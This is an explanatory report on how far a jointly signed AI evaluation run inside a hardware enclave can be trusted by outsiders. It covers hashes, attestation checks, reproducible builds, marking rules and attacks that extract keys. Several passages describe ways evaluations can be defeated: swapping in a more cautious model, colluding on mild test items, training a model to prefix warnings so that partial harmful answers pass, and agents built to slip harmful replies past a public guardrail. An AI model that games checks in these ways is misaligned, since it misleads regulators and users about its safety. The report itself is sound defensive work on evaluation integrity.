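# What a jointly signed enclave evaluation result does and does not prove to outsiders

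## The parties, the enclave and the signed result

An external evaluation of an AI model is a test by someone other than its developer, often to find out whether the model will do something dangerous. One recent form runs inside an enclave (or trusted execution environment), a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The developer loads a confidential model, the evaluator loads confidential tests, and only a score comes out. If both parties sign and publish the score, outsiders must decide what to believe.

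Suppose that developers A and B compete and do not trust each other. B has collected 500 hazardous requests, such as requests for help making a toxin, that a safe model should refuse. The two companies run A's model on them in an enclave. The model complies with 10 of the 500, and A and B both sign a record that gives a failure rate of 2.0%. Unlike the signers, outsiders such as a regulator, a third state, a customer or a journalist have only the signed record and whatever is public. A number that two rivals agree on is better evidence than A's word alone. How much better depends on what each rival was able to check, which is tied to why they needed an enclave.

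### Why neither side hands over its material

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the owner's permission or filters. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training a leading commercial model in the tens of millions of dollars and cite a growing number of statements that treat weight security as a matter of national security. Owners therefore guard their weights, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights just so that it could keep its tests secret.

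B is reluctant to share its test suite, which consists of the prompts it puts to the model and the rules for marking the answers, because the suite loses most of its value once the model has trained on it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such a model to a student who has seen the exam paper in advance, whose perfect score means nothing. A can train on the tests by accident. If B sends its requests through A's ordinary online interface, they arrive on A's servers in plain text, and A may later train on its logs without noticing the test questions among them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Balloccu and colleagues in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in roughly this way, about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks in all. B has two other reasons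 to keep the suite from A. The requests may themselves contain dangerous information, and if A learned how B marks the answers, it could train the model to score well without making it any safer.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. In their definition, each party has a private set, the information it wants to keep from the other, and a required set, the information it needs from the other for the evaluation. There is a privacy problem when one party's private set overlaps with the other's required set, and the problem is mutual when this happens in both directions. A's weights and B's requests are a clear example, because the model cannot answer unless some computer holds both.

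Without special hardware, somebody has to take a risk. Rajore and colleagues, considering competing developers, sort the options by who has to be trusted. B can send its requests to A and trust A not to keep them. A can send its weights to B and trust B to guard them and run the test correctly. Or both can trust a neutral host with their files. NIST, the US standards institute, has announced a programme that tests volunteered models on blind data in a sequestered environment, but rivals in different countries may not find a host that both accept. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, says in its announcement *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that doubts about who saw what weaken confidence in AI evaluation as a whole.

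Cryptography alone can compute a result from two secret inputs without a trusted host, but it is slow. When Rajore and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, each test item took about 12 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds on an ordinary machine, and a set of 5,153 items needed nearly 200 terabytes of traffic. In an enclave, the same model ran about 1% slower than with no protection. This efficiency is the main reason to use an enclave, but it requires A and B to trust the company that made the chip.

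### Hashes, signatures, enclaves and attestation reports

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A public formula turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, and changing any part of the file gives a different string. Nobody can work back from the string to the contents. So A can publish the hash of its weights without revealing them, and anyone who later gets the file can check that it is the one A hashed. A hash published to fix a secret file now and reveal it later is called a commitment. The owner usually adds a random number to the file before hashing, because otherwise a reader could guess the contents and test each guess. Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box whose owner can open it later but can no longer change the contents. An outsider cannot learn from the hash of B's test suite whether the 500 requests are hard, easy or 500 copies of the same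 one.

To sign a message digitally, the signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature over it. The signer also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against the message. If somebody changes 2.0% to 0.2% after A has signed, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of A's private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true.

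According to Trask and colleagues, the operator of an ordinary computer can wrong its users by reading their data or by pretending to run one program while running another. To protect the data, the chip makes a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who looks there finds only scrambled data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on one maker's enclaves, explains that users must still trust the chip maker and the program inside the enclave, and must trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. The operator can also switch the enclave off at any time.

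The attestation report guards against the false program. The chip hashes the enclave's software as it loads, and this hash is the measurement. On AMD's chips, changing one byte or loading the same pieces in a different order gives a different measurement. The chip signs a report containing the measurement with a key derived from secrets fused into the chip at the factory, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that anyone can use to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The report also has a small free field, 64 bytes long on AMD's chips, which the enclave's software fills. A checker can send a random number and look for it in that field to confirm that the report is new. Or the software can put the hash of a longer document there, so that the chip's signature covers the whole document.

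To interpret a measurement, the checker needs to compare it with a reference value, which is the measurement the right software should give. The checker can get this value by rebuilding the software from its published source. Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show how the program behaves, so software with a hidden back door still gets a valid report. The measurement also doesn't cover anything that arrives after startup, which is when A's weights and B's requests normally arrive. The chip's signature covers them only if the evaluation code, the program that runs the model on the tests and computes the result, hashes them and passes the hashes into the free field.

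### One evaluation, from agreement to signatures

Trask and colleagues explain the idea with an old puzzle. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal a bank balance. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. One of them starts an enclave with this program in it. Both check the attestation report before either sends in a balance.

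A and B do the same with bigger files. They agree on the evaluation code, the marking rules and what may leave the enclave, here one count and one percentage. One of them, say A, rents a machine and starts the enclave. In the seven-step procedure of Trask and colleagues, this gives A a single privilege, the power to turn the enclave off. A 2024 rehearsal on public material and a 2026 pilot with a proprietary Google model put this procedure into practice. If A's and B's programs have to fit together closely, each side can first give the other a dummy model or dummy tests to practise on.

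A and B then each request an attestation report, each with its own random number. Each checks the chip's signature and compares the measurement with a reference value that it computed itself or got from someone it trusts, so neither has to take the other's word at this stage. If either check fails, a party can withhold its files, and there is no evaluation. If all the checks pass, A encrypts its weights and B encrypts its 500 requests so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and both upload.

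The code that runs A's model may contain trade secrets, and so may B's marking code, so A and B, unlike the millionaires, may not both be able to read the whole program. Trask and colleagues let each party black out portions of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden portions call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Each party reviews the code it can see, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve.

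Then the model answers the 500 requests, and the evaluation code marks the answers, counts 10 failures and computes a failure rate of 2.0%. A run of this size is practical. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran 500 prompts per benchmark on a compressed version of the open model Llama 3.1 in a prototype enclave, and on one benchmark the model failed to refuse and gave toxic output in 2.4% of cases. In their design, the enclave's attestation ties the result to hashes of the model, the code and the test data, and the attested result goes into a public log. A and B add their own signatures and publish the signed record, which contains the result, the hashes, the settings, the attestation report and both signatures.

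### What the signers know and the outsider has to take on trust

When A signs, it knows first-hand which weights it uploaded, that it reviewed and approved the code, and that its own random number came back in the attestation report. It also knows it could have refused to take part at any point before the upload. B knows the same things, except that it supplied requests instead of weights. Both had a strong motive to check the enclave properly, since a careless check might have exposed their secrets. That motive gives an outsider some evidence that the enclave was sound, though it is stronger evidence that the secrets stayed secret than that the score is right.

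The outsider did not upload or approve anything. It reads the attestation report afterwards, and the report contains no random number that the outsider supplied. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a related system in which a regulator can recompute the hash of any input it can see and compare it with the attested hash. For a private input, the design assumes that the owner has published a commitment, and the regulator can check the attested hash only against that. A's and B's inputs are both private, so a regulator may be able to establish that the enclave loaded the same file whose hash A published last month without knowing what the file contains.

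Although both parties signed the record, two of its claims have only one witness each, and the other signer is in the same position as an outsider. B never saw A's weights, so B's signature adds little to A's word about which model was in the enclave. A's signature likewise adds little to B's word that the requests were hazardous, because A never saw them.

The steps above protect A and B from each other, and both from the operator of the machine, but they don't protect a regulator from A and B colluding. If both companies feared new regulation, they might decide that a low failure rate would suit them. B could then fill the test suite with 500 mild requests and label them hazardous. The chip would be genuine, the measurement would match the reference value, the code would count correctly and both signatures would verify, and the regulator would still not know that the requests were mild.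 Rivalry makes this less likely, because B would ordinarily gain from a bad score for A, but the regulator has to guess at B's motives. Schnabl and colleagues partly address this problem by having the regulator agree on the code and the test data with the auditor beforehand. A regulator who does that has taken part in the evaluation and is no longer an outsider, and most people who read a published score will not have had the chance to do the same.

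### The questions to ask, in order

An outsider with the record from A and B has five questions to ask. This order makes sense because a bad answer to an early question can remove the basis for the later ones.

1. What exactly did A, B and the chip sign? Signatures on the figure 2.0% alone are worth much less than signatures that also cover the hashes of the weights, the requests and the code.
2. Can the outsider rely on the hardware and the code? The chip has to be genuine and unbroken, and the program in the enclave has to have done what A and B say it did.
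3. What can B's test suite show? B chose the requests and the marking rules, and another 500 requests might have given another rate.
4. Is the model in the enclave the deployed model, the one that users actually reach with its instructions, tools and filters? Bucknall and colleagues point out that an owner can have a commercial incentive to submit one version for testing and sell another.
5. Did A and B select or arrange the result? They may have run the test several times and published the run they liked, or settled beforehand what it would find.

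## What the signatures cover, field by field

A digital signature covers only the exact text that was signed. Before assessing the 2.0% figure, the outsider has to find out what text A and B signed and what text the chip signed. The table shows a record of their evaluation that would support all the later checks.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of a list of every file in A's model, each with its own hash |
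| Test suite | Hash of B's 500 requests and marking rules, plus a random number |
| Evaluation code | Hash of the program that ran the model, marked the answers and counted the failures |
| Settings | Any instructions the model received before each request, the length limit on answers, the amount of randomness in its choice of words |
| GPU report | Signed statement from the graphics processor about its own state |
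| Result | 10 failures in 500 requests, 2.0% |
| Nonces | One single-use random number from A and one from B |
| Time | When the run ended, and whose clock gave the time |

These fields form the body of the record. The chip's attestation report and the signatures of A and B come after it.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list. For an attested evaluation, it requires hashes of the model, the test data, the score and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. It also requires a report from the graphics processor (GPU), where a large model does most of its arithmetic. Without that report, an operator could attach an unprotected GPU to a sound enclave and outsiders would not know.

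Their list for evaluating a model omits the settings, which their list for training one includes. This matters because settings can change the score. When Schnabl and colleagues tested a model for toxic answers, they told it to be a helpful assistant, cut off each answer at 256 tokens (about a thousand characters) and skipped any prompt too long for the model to take in at once. If A's model had been told to refuse every question about chemistry, it would probably have failed less often. If the code had skipped B's 40 longest requests, the same 10 failures would have been out of 460 requests instead of 500.

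### How one hash ties the record to the chip

The 64-byte free field on AMD's chips fits only two SHA-256 hashes, and the record holds more than two. The evaluation code therefore writes the body of the record, hashes it and requests an attestation report from the chip with that hash in the field. The chip signs the measurement and the hash together. A and B then each sign a single file that contains the body and the report. Because the report contains the body's hash, the body must be written first and cannot include the report.

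The outsider checks the published file by hashing the body, comparing the result with the free field, and then verifying the chip's signature on the report and the companies' signatures on the whole. Even a change in the record's spacing makes the comparison fail, so A and B should publish the original file as well as any web page that displays it. Blacking out a field afterwards would also make it fail, so if they want to keep the settings confidential, they have to decide that before the run and enter a hash of the settings instead.

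Both companies should sign the same file. If A signs the full record but B signs only a press statement containing the figure 2.0%, B has not agreed that the figure belongs to these weights or these requests, and it could later say it meant a different run.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes another arrangement, for funding agencies that use an AI model to score proposals. The enclave creates a fresh signing key when it starts, and the attestation report certifies that key. The enclave then uses the key to sign a bundle containing hashes of the proposal, the full model input and the output. This is convenient when one enclave produces many records, but the outsider must also check that the software never releases the key and signs only records it made itself.

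### From valid signatures to a failure rate

Valid signatures show that certain keys signed certain strings. To conclude something about A's model from that, the outsider needs four steps, each with its own premise.

1. A and B signed this record. This assumes that the public keys really belong to A and B and that nobody else had the private keys.
2. A genuine chip reported this measurement together with this record's hash. This assumes that the manufacturer's certificates check out, which the next section takes up, and that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key.
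3. The agreed evaluation code wrote the record. This assumes that the measurement matches the reference value, that this software lets only the agreed code fill the free field, and that nobody changed the software after it started.
4. That code, run on the files with these hashes, counted 10 failures in 500 requests. This assumes that the code hashes the same files it uses and reports the count correctly.

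The first step can fail because anyone can create a key and label it with A's name. The outsider should therefore get A's public key from a source other than the record, such as A's own website or a certificate authority.

The third step depends on what happens after startup. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave whose software still allows remote logins. An administrator could log in and alter the program after the chip had signed the measurement, and the report would look the same. In their procedure, A and B upload their code to an enclave that is already running, so the measurement identifies only the software that receives the code. That software has to hash the evaluation code when it arrives and enter the hash in the record, or the third step fails.

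The fourth step is the easiest to overlook. Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, wrote down in mathematical form what secure chips of this kind are meant to do. In simplified notation, the chip runs a program on an input and signs a tuple:

outp = prog(inp)

σ = Sign(idx, eid, prog, outp)

The chip signs idx, which identifies the session; eid, a random number that identifies the enclave; prog, the program; and outp, the program's output. It does not sign the input, inp. If the evaluation code outputs only "2.0%", the signature shows that this program gave 2.0% on some input. A could have loaded a small model that refuses nearly everything, and the signature would be just as valid.

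The remedy is to make the hashes of the inputs part of the output. Write W for the weights, T for the test suite, S for the settings and H for the hash function. The program should output

outp = (H(W), H(T), H(S), 10 of 500)

The chip signs the hashes because they are part of the program's output. If the program reports the hash of the model it runs, then the file it used when counting the failures had the hash H(W). Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so that file is the one A uploaded. But the chip's signature doesn't show that the program reports the right hash. A program that printed the hash of one model while running another would get an equally valid signature, so somebody has to read the code to rule this out.

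If A or B has blacked out part of its code, the tool that checks those passages guards against leaks but does not show that hidden marking code marks correctly. An outsider should therefore ask whether anyone other than the owner has read the code that determines what counts as a failure.

The files must also stay the same between hashing and use. If the test data sits on an ordinary disk outside the enclave, the operator could let the program hash one version and then swap in another. Chantasantitam and colleagues deal with this by hashing each item, together with its position in the data set, at the moment the program reads it. The program can instead copy the whole data set into protected memory, which would easily hold five hundred short requests, and hash it there.

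Pass and colleagues do not claim that any existing chip meets their model, and they call proving this an open challenge. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) partly addresses it, with computer-checked proofs that Intel's SGX enclaves and an academic design called Sanctum satisfy an idealised model against certain specified attackers. Definitions also vary. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adopts one in which the signed report covers the input as well as the output. Even under that definition, software on AMD hardware has to supply the hashes of the inputs, because AMD's report has no separate field for them.

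A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing its data, would remove the need to trust the chip in the second step. Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues note in *Confidential Computing Proofs* that producing such proofs is a large burden, and Bicakci considers them too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. Someone would still need to examine the program, because a proof can also show that a bad marking program ran correctly.

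### The audit step of *Attestable Audits*

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that comes close to the record above. It ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, and used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. The three benchmarks covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries of news articles and toxic conversations. Because the enclave had no GPU, the model produced fewer than two tokens a second.

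In the audit step, the developer and the auditor check the enclave's attestation report and upload their encrypted files, as A and B do. The enclave runs the audit code in a sandbox, which keeps the code and the model from interfering with the rest of the software. The code outputs one aggregate score. The enclave then hashes what it received, publishes the score with a second attestation report, and shuts down.

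According to the paper's text, this second report binds the model, the audit code and the data to the score. But the paper's pseudocode passes only two hashes to the attestation function, one for the model and one for the audit material, and publishes the score separately. Software built exactly to that listing would produce a chip-signed statement that this audit was run on this model, along with an unsigned score that anyone could change. The omission is probably a slip, because the listing for a later step includes the score. Even so, an outsider should check what went into the free field and not rely on a description of it.

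The design also uses a single hash for the audit code and the data together. If the code is public and the data secret, outsiders can't recompute that hash, so they can't confirm that the public code is what ran. Using two separate hashes, as in the table, avoids this problem with no real drawback.

Runs with identical hashes can also produce different scores. The compressed model had a 2.4% failure rate on the toxicity benchmark, but 2.0% and 1.7% in two runs on ordinary machines. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. The record from A and B therefore covers only one run, and a repeat with the same files could give 9 failures or 12 without anyone cheating.

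### What a hash of a secret file is worth

An outsider can't read the requests in B's test suite or judge their quality from its hash. But if two records contain the same hash, the outsider can tell that both runs used the same file.

The random number that an owner adds before hashing, called a salt, matters most when the contents are easy to guess. Suppose A and B wanted to keep their result private for a month and published only an unsalted hash of the number of failures. Anyone with a laptop could hash all 501 possible numbers, from 0 to 500, and find the match almost instantly. The contents of a short settings file are nearly as easy to guess. B has to upload its salt with the requests so that the evaluation code can compute the same salted hash and enter it in the record.

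The same file hashed with two different salts gives two unrelated hashes, so an outsider can't tell when A has submitted the same model twice. There is a case for leaving the salt out for weights, because nobody can guess billions of numbers, and an unsalted hash would let an outsider check whether A's supposedly confidential model is a copy of one that anyone can download.

Once B has retired the 500 requests, it might open its commitment by publishing the file and the salt, which would let outsiders read the requests and judge how hazardous they were, but the commitment doesn't force it to. With one hash for the entire suite, B can only reveal all the requests or none. If B instead salts and hashes each request separately and commits to the list of hashes, a regulator can pick 20 requests and ask B to open those, while the other 480 stay secret. Each request needs its own salt because otherwise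 A could test guesses against the list one request at a time.

A large model usually comes as many files, which complicates signing the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher makes a manifest, which lists every file with its hash, and signs the manifest as a whole. The manifest can include the configuration files and the tokenizer, which affect how the model behaves even when the weights stay the same. NVIDIA signs the models it hosts in its public catalogue this way. The signature shows who published the model and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the model is safe.

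A and B could put the hash of such a manifest in the weights field, but they would also need to agree on how to produce the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry gives a file's path as well as its hash, and that the software can hash files whole or in pieces, with a choice of two hash functions. The same model therefore produces a different manifest if someone renames a folder, chooses the other hash function, saves the weights in another file format, or splits them over eight files instead of four.

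Matching hashes are therefore strong evidence that two files are the same, but different hashes are only weak evidence that two models differ. If the hash in the record differs from one A published last month, A may have swapped the model or merely repackaged it. Chantasantitam and colleagues offer a way to settle such cases for data sets. The enclave reads the data once, computes both kinds of fingerprint and reports that they came from the same source. For models, Schnabl and colleagues use a preparation step to link the hash of a full model to that of its compressed version.

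### What the companies' own signatures add

The chip's signature does not name A or B. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's report normally identifies the individual chip, but that cloud providers can use a different key that hides the chip's identity too. Anyone could rent such a machine, load some model and publish a genuine attestation report with A's name written above it. By signing, A claims that the hash in the weights field is that of its own model, and B makes the same claim about its test suite.

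By signing, the companies also agree to release the result. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, both parties approve the run before either knows the score, and they can arrange for only one of them to receive it. Signing the finished record is a separate decision, which each company makes after seeing the score.

A signature also makes later denial difficult. If A's model causes harm next year, A cannot plausibly claim that it never accepted the 2.0%, or that the test used different weights, unless it can show that somebody stole its key. Pass and colleagues describe a related drawback. A party that receives an attestation can use it to prove to a third party that somebody with a secure chip took part, even if the participants wanted to keep that private. For a published safety result, this is an advantage, and the companies' signatures also identify who took part.

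A and B read the same number from the same program, so the second signature is not a second measurement. If a bug in the marking code missed 30 harmful answers, both would sign 2.0% in good faith when the true rate was 8.0%, and more signatures would not reveal the error. B would supply a second measurement if it reran the test on another machine with its own marking code. Two signatures may reflect two careful reviews of the code, which have some value, but the record should then say that each company did such a review. If the signers have agreed to mislead, which a later section discusses, the second signature adds nothing.

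### What is lost when something is missing

Real records will often be thinner than the one in the table. Each omission leaves room for something in particular to go wrong unnoticed.

| Missing from the record | What could have happened |
|---|---|
| Weights hash | A loaded a more cautious model than the one it names |
| Test suite hash | B later publishes 500 different requests as the originals |
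| Evaluation code hash | A different program marked the answers |
| Settings | The model had instructions to refuse almost everything |
| GPU report | The operator used an unprotected GPU and altered the answers |
| Number of requests | The 2.0% was 1 failure in 50 |
| Time and nonces | The companies present an old result as a new one |

The last row needs care even when those fields are present. AMD's report, as Asad and colleagues describe it, has no date in it, and Pass and colleagues treat a trustworthy clock as optional, so the time in the record may come from a machine that A controls. Bicakci's design gets a timestamp from an outside authority, which would show that the record existed by a certain day but not that the run was recent. The nonces from A and B don't help the outsider, who cannot tell when either company chose its nonce. A number that a regulator published on the morning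 of the run would help, because nobody could have put it in an older record.

The time hashing takes is a poor reason to leave out the hashes. When Chantasantitam and colleagues evaluated an 8-billion-parameter model on a standard knowledge test, a run of about eight minutes, hashing and attestation took about 2.5% of the time with the test data in protected memory and about 11% with the data on disk.

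Outsiders lose the most when A and B publish the body of the record with their signatures but withhold the attestation report. A and B may say that they each checked the report and found it in order, and that may well be true. But the outsider is stuck at the first of the four steps, with only the two companies' word that a genuine chip ran the right program. The hashes would still commit A and B to particular files, which a court or regulator could later ask to see, but only the companies' word would connect those files to the 2.0% figure.

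## Checking the hardware and the code

If A and B publish the attestation report, the outsider no longer has to take their word that a genuine chip started a particular program. Checking the report takes minutes with free software, although a report forged with a stolen key can pass every check. Checking whether the program marked the answers properly takes much longer.

### Checking an AMD report

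The steps below follow the procedure that Asad and colleagues give for AMD's chips. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* lists commands for fetching the report and the certificates.

1. Do the certificates lead back to AMD? With its root key, AMD certifies one key for each chip family, and with that key it certifies individual chips. The outsider can download all the certificates from AMD but should compare the root with a copy it obtained separately. Otherwise someone who controls the network could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it.
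2. Has AMD withdrawn any of the certificates? AMD publishes a revocation list, and a signature from a key on that list is worthless.
3. Is the firmware recent enough? Firmware is the chip's built-in software, and old versions have known flaws. The signing key changes with the firmware version. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that the chip's certificate states the version, so the outsider can compare it with the one in the report. The acceptable minimum depends on the processor. For one flaw, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives a minimum of 28 for its EPYC 9004 processors and 5 for the 9005 series.
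4. Does the chip's signature match the report?
5. Is the debug flag off? With debugging on, the machine's operator can read and change the enclave's memory.
6. Does the measurement match the reference value?
7. Does the free field contain the hash of the record's body? If not, the report may be genuine but belong to some other run.

Someone who stops after the fourth step has learned only that an AMD chip signed something. The report also shows which protections were active, which even the full list of steps doesn't check. Some fixes are visible only in that part of the report. For a flaw AMD fixed in late 2025, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* tells customers to look for a particular bit in the report, and on one processor family the fix left a relevant version number unchanged.

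None of these steps covers the GPU, which has its own processor and memory. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's H100 handles this. Each GPU has its own identity and certificates, and measures its own firmware. Software in the enclave requests the GPU's report at startup, sets up an encrypted link to the GPU, and can bundle the GPU's report with the enclave's. The outsider then repeats the checks on certificates, revocation, firmware and signature against NVIDIA's keys. Large models usually run on several GPUs, and each needs its own report. The outsider should also confirm that the enclave's software refuses to load the weights until every GPU has passed, since otherwise the record could contain a good report from a GPU that wasn't used in the evaluation.

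### What a valid report proves

Asad and colleagues list five things that attestation proves and five that it does not.

| Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|
| Genuine AMD hardware, with its enclave protection running, produced the report | The operator's software outside the enclave behaves properly |
| The chip had a particular firmware version | No information leaks through side channels, such as the timing of operations |
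| The enclave started with particular measured software | That software is correct or secure |
| The enclave's software put particular data in the free field | Nobody has compromised the enclave since it started |
| A particular party authorised the launch, if that party signed the expected measurement beforehand | The software does what its supplier claims |

Side channels mainly threaten A's and B's secrets, not the score. The operator's conduct outside the enclave matters because the operator could run another test in a second enclave, which a later section covers. The other three items in the right-hand column bear directly on the 2.0%.

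In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) credits Sadeghi and Stüble with pointing out in 2004 that a measurement only identifies software. Imamura adds that a checker who gets the reference value from the software's owner has to trust the owner about everything else.

On a typical AMD machine, the measurement covers the firmware that starts the enclave, the core of the operating system, a small set of initial files, the startup command and the state of the processor. It doesn't cover disks the system attaches later or anything it downloads. Measured code can extend the coverage to new files by hashing each one before using it. Tinfoil, a company whose AI service runs in enclaves, puts a commitment to its configuration file in the startup command. The first program to run, which is also measured, enforces that configuration. Linux also has a feature that logs the hash of each file as the system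 opens it. Later software can add to this log but not rewrite it. An outsider with the log can compare every entry with a list of approved files.

These chains often have gaps. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system. A complete measurement includes feature flags, environment variables and the options passed to a program when it starts. If A's instructions to its model came from an unmeasured environment variable, A could change them without changing the measurement. Similarly, if the enclave hashes the full weights and then compresses them, the hash doesn't identify the compressed model that answered B's requests.

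### Reproducible and attestable builds

People review source code, but an enclave runs the program compiled from it. The outsider therefore needs to know that the program in the enclave came from the source they have read. Attackers exploited this gap in 2020 when they broke into the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers added code to the company's updates without changing the source, so reviewing the source would not have revealed the added code.

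A reproducible build gives exactly the same program every time anyone compiles the same source. The outsider compiles the evaluation software, calculates the measurement it should produce and compares that with the attestation report. This is the best way to get a reference value, because it doesn't depend on A, B or a chip maker. Making a build reproducible is laborious, because a timestamp, a folder name or the order in which the computer lists files can change the output, and everything the software depends on has to be reproducible too. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The method also requires public source code, and it protects outsiders only if somebody independent rebuilds the software.

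Hugenroth and colleagues propose doing the build inside an enclave instead. The enclave hashes the source, compiles it in a sandbox that cannot alter that hash, and then hashes the finished program. The attestation report ties the two hashes together, and a public log keeps a copy. An outsider only has to check this report, without compiling anything. In tests, the method added about 42 seconds of startup time and made builds about 14% longer, or 62% longer with a stricter sandbox. It successfully built the Linux kernel and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible.

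The certificate is only as trustworthy as the enclave that issued it. Someone who has stolen the kind of signing key that protects the evaluation may also be able to forge the build certificate. The build software also needs its own reference value. *Kettle* (2026), a later system, deals with this by making its own releases reproducible, so an outsider can rebuild the builder once and then rely on it for many programs. It makes sense for A and B to use a reproducible build for the software that receives the files and computes the hashes, since that software can be small and public, and attestable builds for anything too complex or too secret.

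### When part of the evaluation code is secret

If B hides its marking code, or A hides the code that runs its model, the outsider can confirm that the hash in the record matches one that A and B supplied, but must rely on their word for what the code does.

Imamura's proposal, designed mainly for auditing secret code, tries to narrow this gap. It is separate from the similarly named system of Schnabl and colleagues. The owner loads the secret source into two enclaves whose own software is public. One compiles the source and certifies which program it produced. The other runs automated audits on the source and certifies the results. Both certificates contain the same source hash, so the outsider can conclude that the program in use came from source that got those results.

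So far the prototype issues only the audit certificate. It scans Python code for security flaws with a standard tool, which might flag a dangerous function call but not a lenient marking rule. A more useful audit would run B's secret marking code on several hundred public answers that people had already marked, and certify how often the code's marks matched theirs. Imamura's format would allow this, since an audit result can be a score.

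Imamura warns that an owner can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the party relying on the result should say in advance which audit it requires. B could also write marking code that recognises the public answers and treats them specially. To prevent this, B should commit to its code before somebody else chooses the answers. More simply, an independent reviewer could read the code in confidence and sign a statement containing its hash. The outsider then has to trust one more person, but a human reader is more likely than a security scanner to notice an unreasonable rule.

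### A correctly attested but misleading score

Suppose A's model fully complied with 10 of B's 500 requests and fully refused 445. For the other 45, it began with a warning and then gave some of the dangerous steps. B's marking rule counts only complete answers as failures, so these 45 partial answers count as refusals.

| How the rule treats the 45 partial answers | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
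| As refusals | 10 | 2.0% |
| As half a failure each | 32.5 | 6.5% |
| As failures | 55 | 11.0% |

All seven steps of the hardware check would pass with any of these rules. The code ran as written on the right files and counted correctly. B may have had a good reason for the rule, if a partial recipe is useless. But a reader who sees "2.0% failure rate" will probably assume that the model refused the other 98%. The outsider can check this assumption only by reading the rule or seeing separate counts of full answers, partial answers and refusals. The evaluation code could publish those counts without revealing any of the requests.

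Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, found the same gap in a related system. A guardrail is a filter that checks what an AI agent says or does. Users of an online agent can't normally tell whether its developer has switched the guardrail on. In this system, a public guardrail runs as measured code in an enclave, and the developer's private agent is loaded afterwards. Each reply can come with an attestation report containing a hash of the user's message and the reply. When the researchers altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply, the checks detected every change. Producing replies took 25% to 38% longer than without the enclave.

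They nevertheless warn against presenting this as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tried, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. If B's marking code also caught only 54% of harmful answers and raised no false alarms, the 10 failures it found would suggest a true total of 18 or 19. They also warn that a dishonest developer can study the guardrail, because it is public, and design an agent that gets harmful replies past it. Those replies would still carry a valid proof that the guardrail had run.

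A could do the same with B's marking rule. If A knew that B counted a partial answer as a refusal when it began with a warning, A could train its model to begin every answer with a warning. This gives B a legitimate reason to keep the rule secret before the test, but much less reason afterwards. B could commit to the rule before the run and publish it with the result, although it would then need a new rule for its next test of A.

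### What stolen keys can do

All of these checks assume that only a genuine chip can sign with its key. Research published in 2025 and 2026 showed that this is not always true.

The TEE.fail attack, made public in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract keys used to sign attestation reports. Imamura puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. According to a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers behind the attack forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on an enclave in the main processor.

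On AMD's chips, the researchers recovered secrets from inside an enclave, including signing keys that ordinary software held there, but the published accounts do not describe them extracting the chip's own attestation key. The recovery of signing keys matters for designs like Bicakci's, in which the enclave creates its own key and signs records with it.

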